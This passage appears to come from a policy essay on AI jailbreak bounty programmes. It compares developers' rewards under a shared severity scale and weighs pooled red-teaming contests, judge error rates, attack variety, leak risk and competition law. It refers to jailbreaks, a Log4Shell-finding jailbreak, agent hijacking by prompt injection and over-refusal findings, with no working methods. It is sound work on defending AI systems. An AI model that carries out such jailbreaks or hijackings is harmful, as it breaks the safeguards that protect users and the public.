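If several developers attached rewards to these levels, a researcher could compare their offers. Suppose the researcher thinks a month's work on any of the developers' models has a 20% chance of producing a level 2 finding and a 5% chance of producing a level 3 one.

| Developer | Level 2 reward | Level 3 reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
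| A | $5,000 | $30,000 | $2,500 |
| B | $8,000 | $15,000 | $2,350 |

A's maximum is twice B's, but the offers are worth nearly the same to this researcher. Without common grading, the researcher couldn't compare them, because A might put a finding at level 2 that B would put at level 3. Under the rule that reviewers can raise a level but not lower it, a researcher who scored a finding correctly would also know the least it could earn, and would have less reason to discount a posted reward for fear of an unfavourable decision.

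The draft is less suitable for pricing shared flaws. None of its four criteria counts how many developers are affected, since breadth refers to the number of offensive tasks a technique works on. Reviewers also measure capability gain against existing tools, which include other AI models. If one technique unlocked the same help from two developers' models, each developer could argue that its own model added little because the other was available. Both might then give a low score to a flaw that is especially valuable to repair. Anthropic could avoid this by stating that a rival's model counts as an available tool only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak.

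Scores also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been high. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0. This is sensible for judging danger, but a researcher's finding could lose value during three months of work because somebody else released a better model. To avoid this, a developer could set the comparison date at the start of a bounty round.

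Comparable rewards would make it easier for researchers to move to the developer that paid best. Researchers would benefit, but developers would compete harder for them, so common grading alone could worsen the overspending described above. Common grading would help most when combined with faster sharing of reports.

### What a single contest can lose

When several developers rely on one judge, they share that judge's mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 20% of valid findings. If a researcher reports a shared flaw to two developers whose judges err independently, both reject it 4% of the time. In a pooled contest with one judge, it is rejected 20% of the time. Gray Swan bans entrants who let an agent misbehave unattended, and the ban covers future contests as well as the current one, so a mistaken ban would cut a researcher off from every sponsor at once.

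A second judge helps, but how much depends on how the two combine their verdicts. In April 2025 the US AI Safety Institute joined its British counterpart as a judge of the 2025 contest, according to Gray Swan. As an example, assume each judge wrongly rejects 20% of valid findings and wrongly accepts 5% of invalid ones, and that their errors are independent. If a finding needs only one judge's approval, wrongful rejections fall to 4% but wrongful acceptances rise to nearly 10%. If it needs both, wrongful acceptances fall to 0.25% but wrongful rejections rise to 36%. Neither method corrects errors caused by a mistaken rule that both judges follow.

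Pooling can also reduce the variety of tasks. If two separate contests set different tasks, and each has an independent 40% chance of revealing a certain kind of shared flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reveal it. A single contest with one set of tasks would need to raise its chance from 40% to 64% to match that, and a quarter more effort is unlikely to be enough. Weekly changes of scenario, as in Gray Swan's October contest, should reduce this disadvantage.

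A large number of successful attacks can hide a loss of variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research which found that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may consist of the same attack repeated. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes out of 5.7 million attempts in what appears to be its November 2026 contest. Sponsors need to know how many different weaknesses those successes represent. Rewarding the total number of successes, as the 2025 rule for job interviews did, encourages repetition, whereas the requirement for distinct over-refusals does not.

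Sharing a finding with more organisations makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that learns of a flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it before everyone has fixed it, telling four organisations instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 2% to about 8%. Quicker repairs may justify that added risk for a hijacking attack on a shopping agent, but may not for a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons.

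Developers have commercial secrets to protect too, particularly before a release. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public contests use only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan tests models without safeguards in private contests, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Pooled prizes therefore seem best suited to released agents, which any attacker can already reach, and less so to the invitation-only biology programmes. Developers could still pool the results of those programmes in a limited way. For instance, they could let a government institute test whether a method found on one model works on the others and warn only the developers affected.

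Competition law could be a more serious obstacle, depending on what the developers agree to. In the United States and the European Union, competing buyers who agree on how much to pay can break the law, just as sellers can by fixing prices. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to cap their biology rewards at $35,000, they would stop bidding against each other for researchers and save money at the researchers' expense, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Contributing to an additional prize, as Gray Swan's sponsors did, is easier to defend if each developer can still set its own programme's rewards.

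A common severity scale falls between these two arrangements. Developers who agree on what counts as a level 3 flaw can still set their own rewards for it, but they can more easily observe and match each other's rewards. They could reduce the legal risk by having an outside body maintain the scale and by not discussing future rewards. Funding a joint prize for shared flaws would require them to discuss money, but only to add to what researchers can earn.
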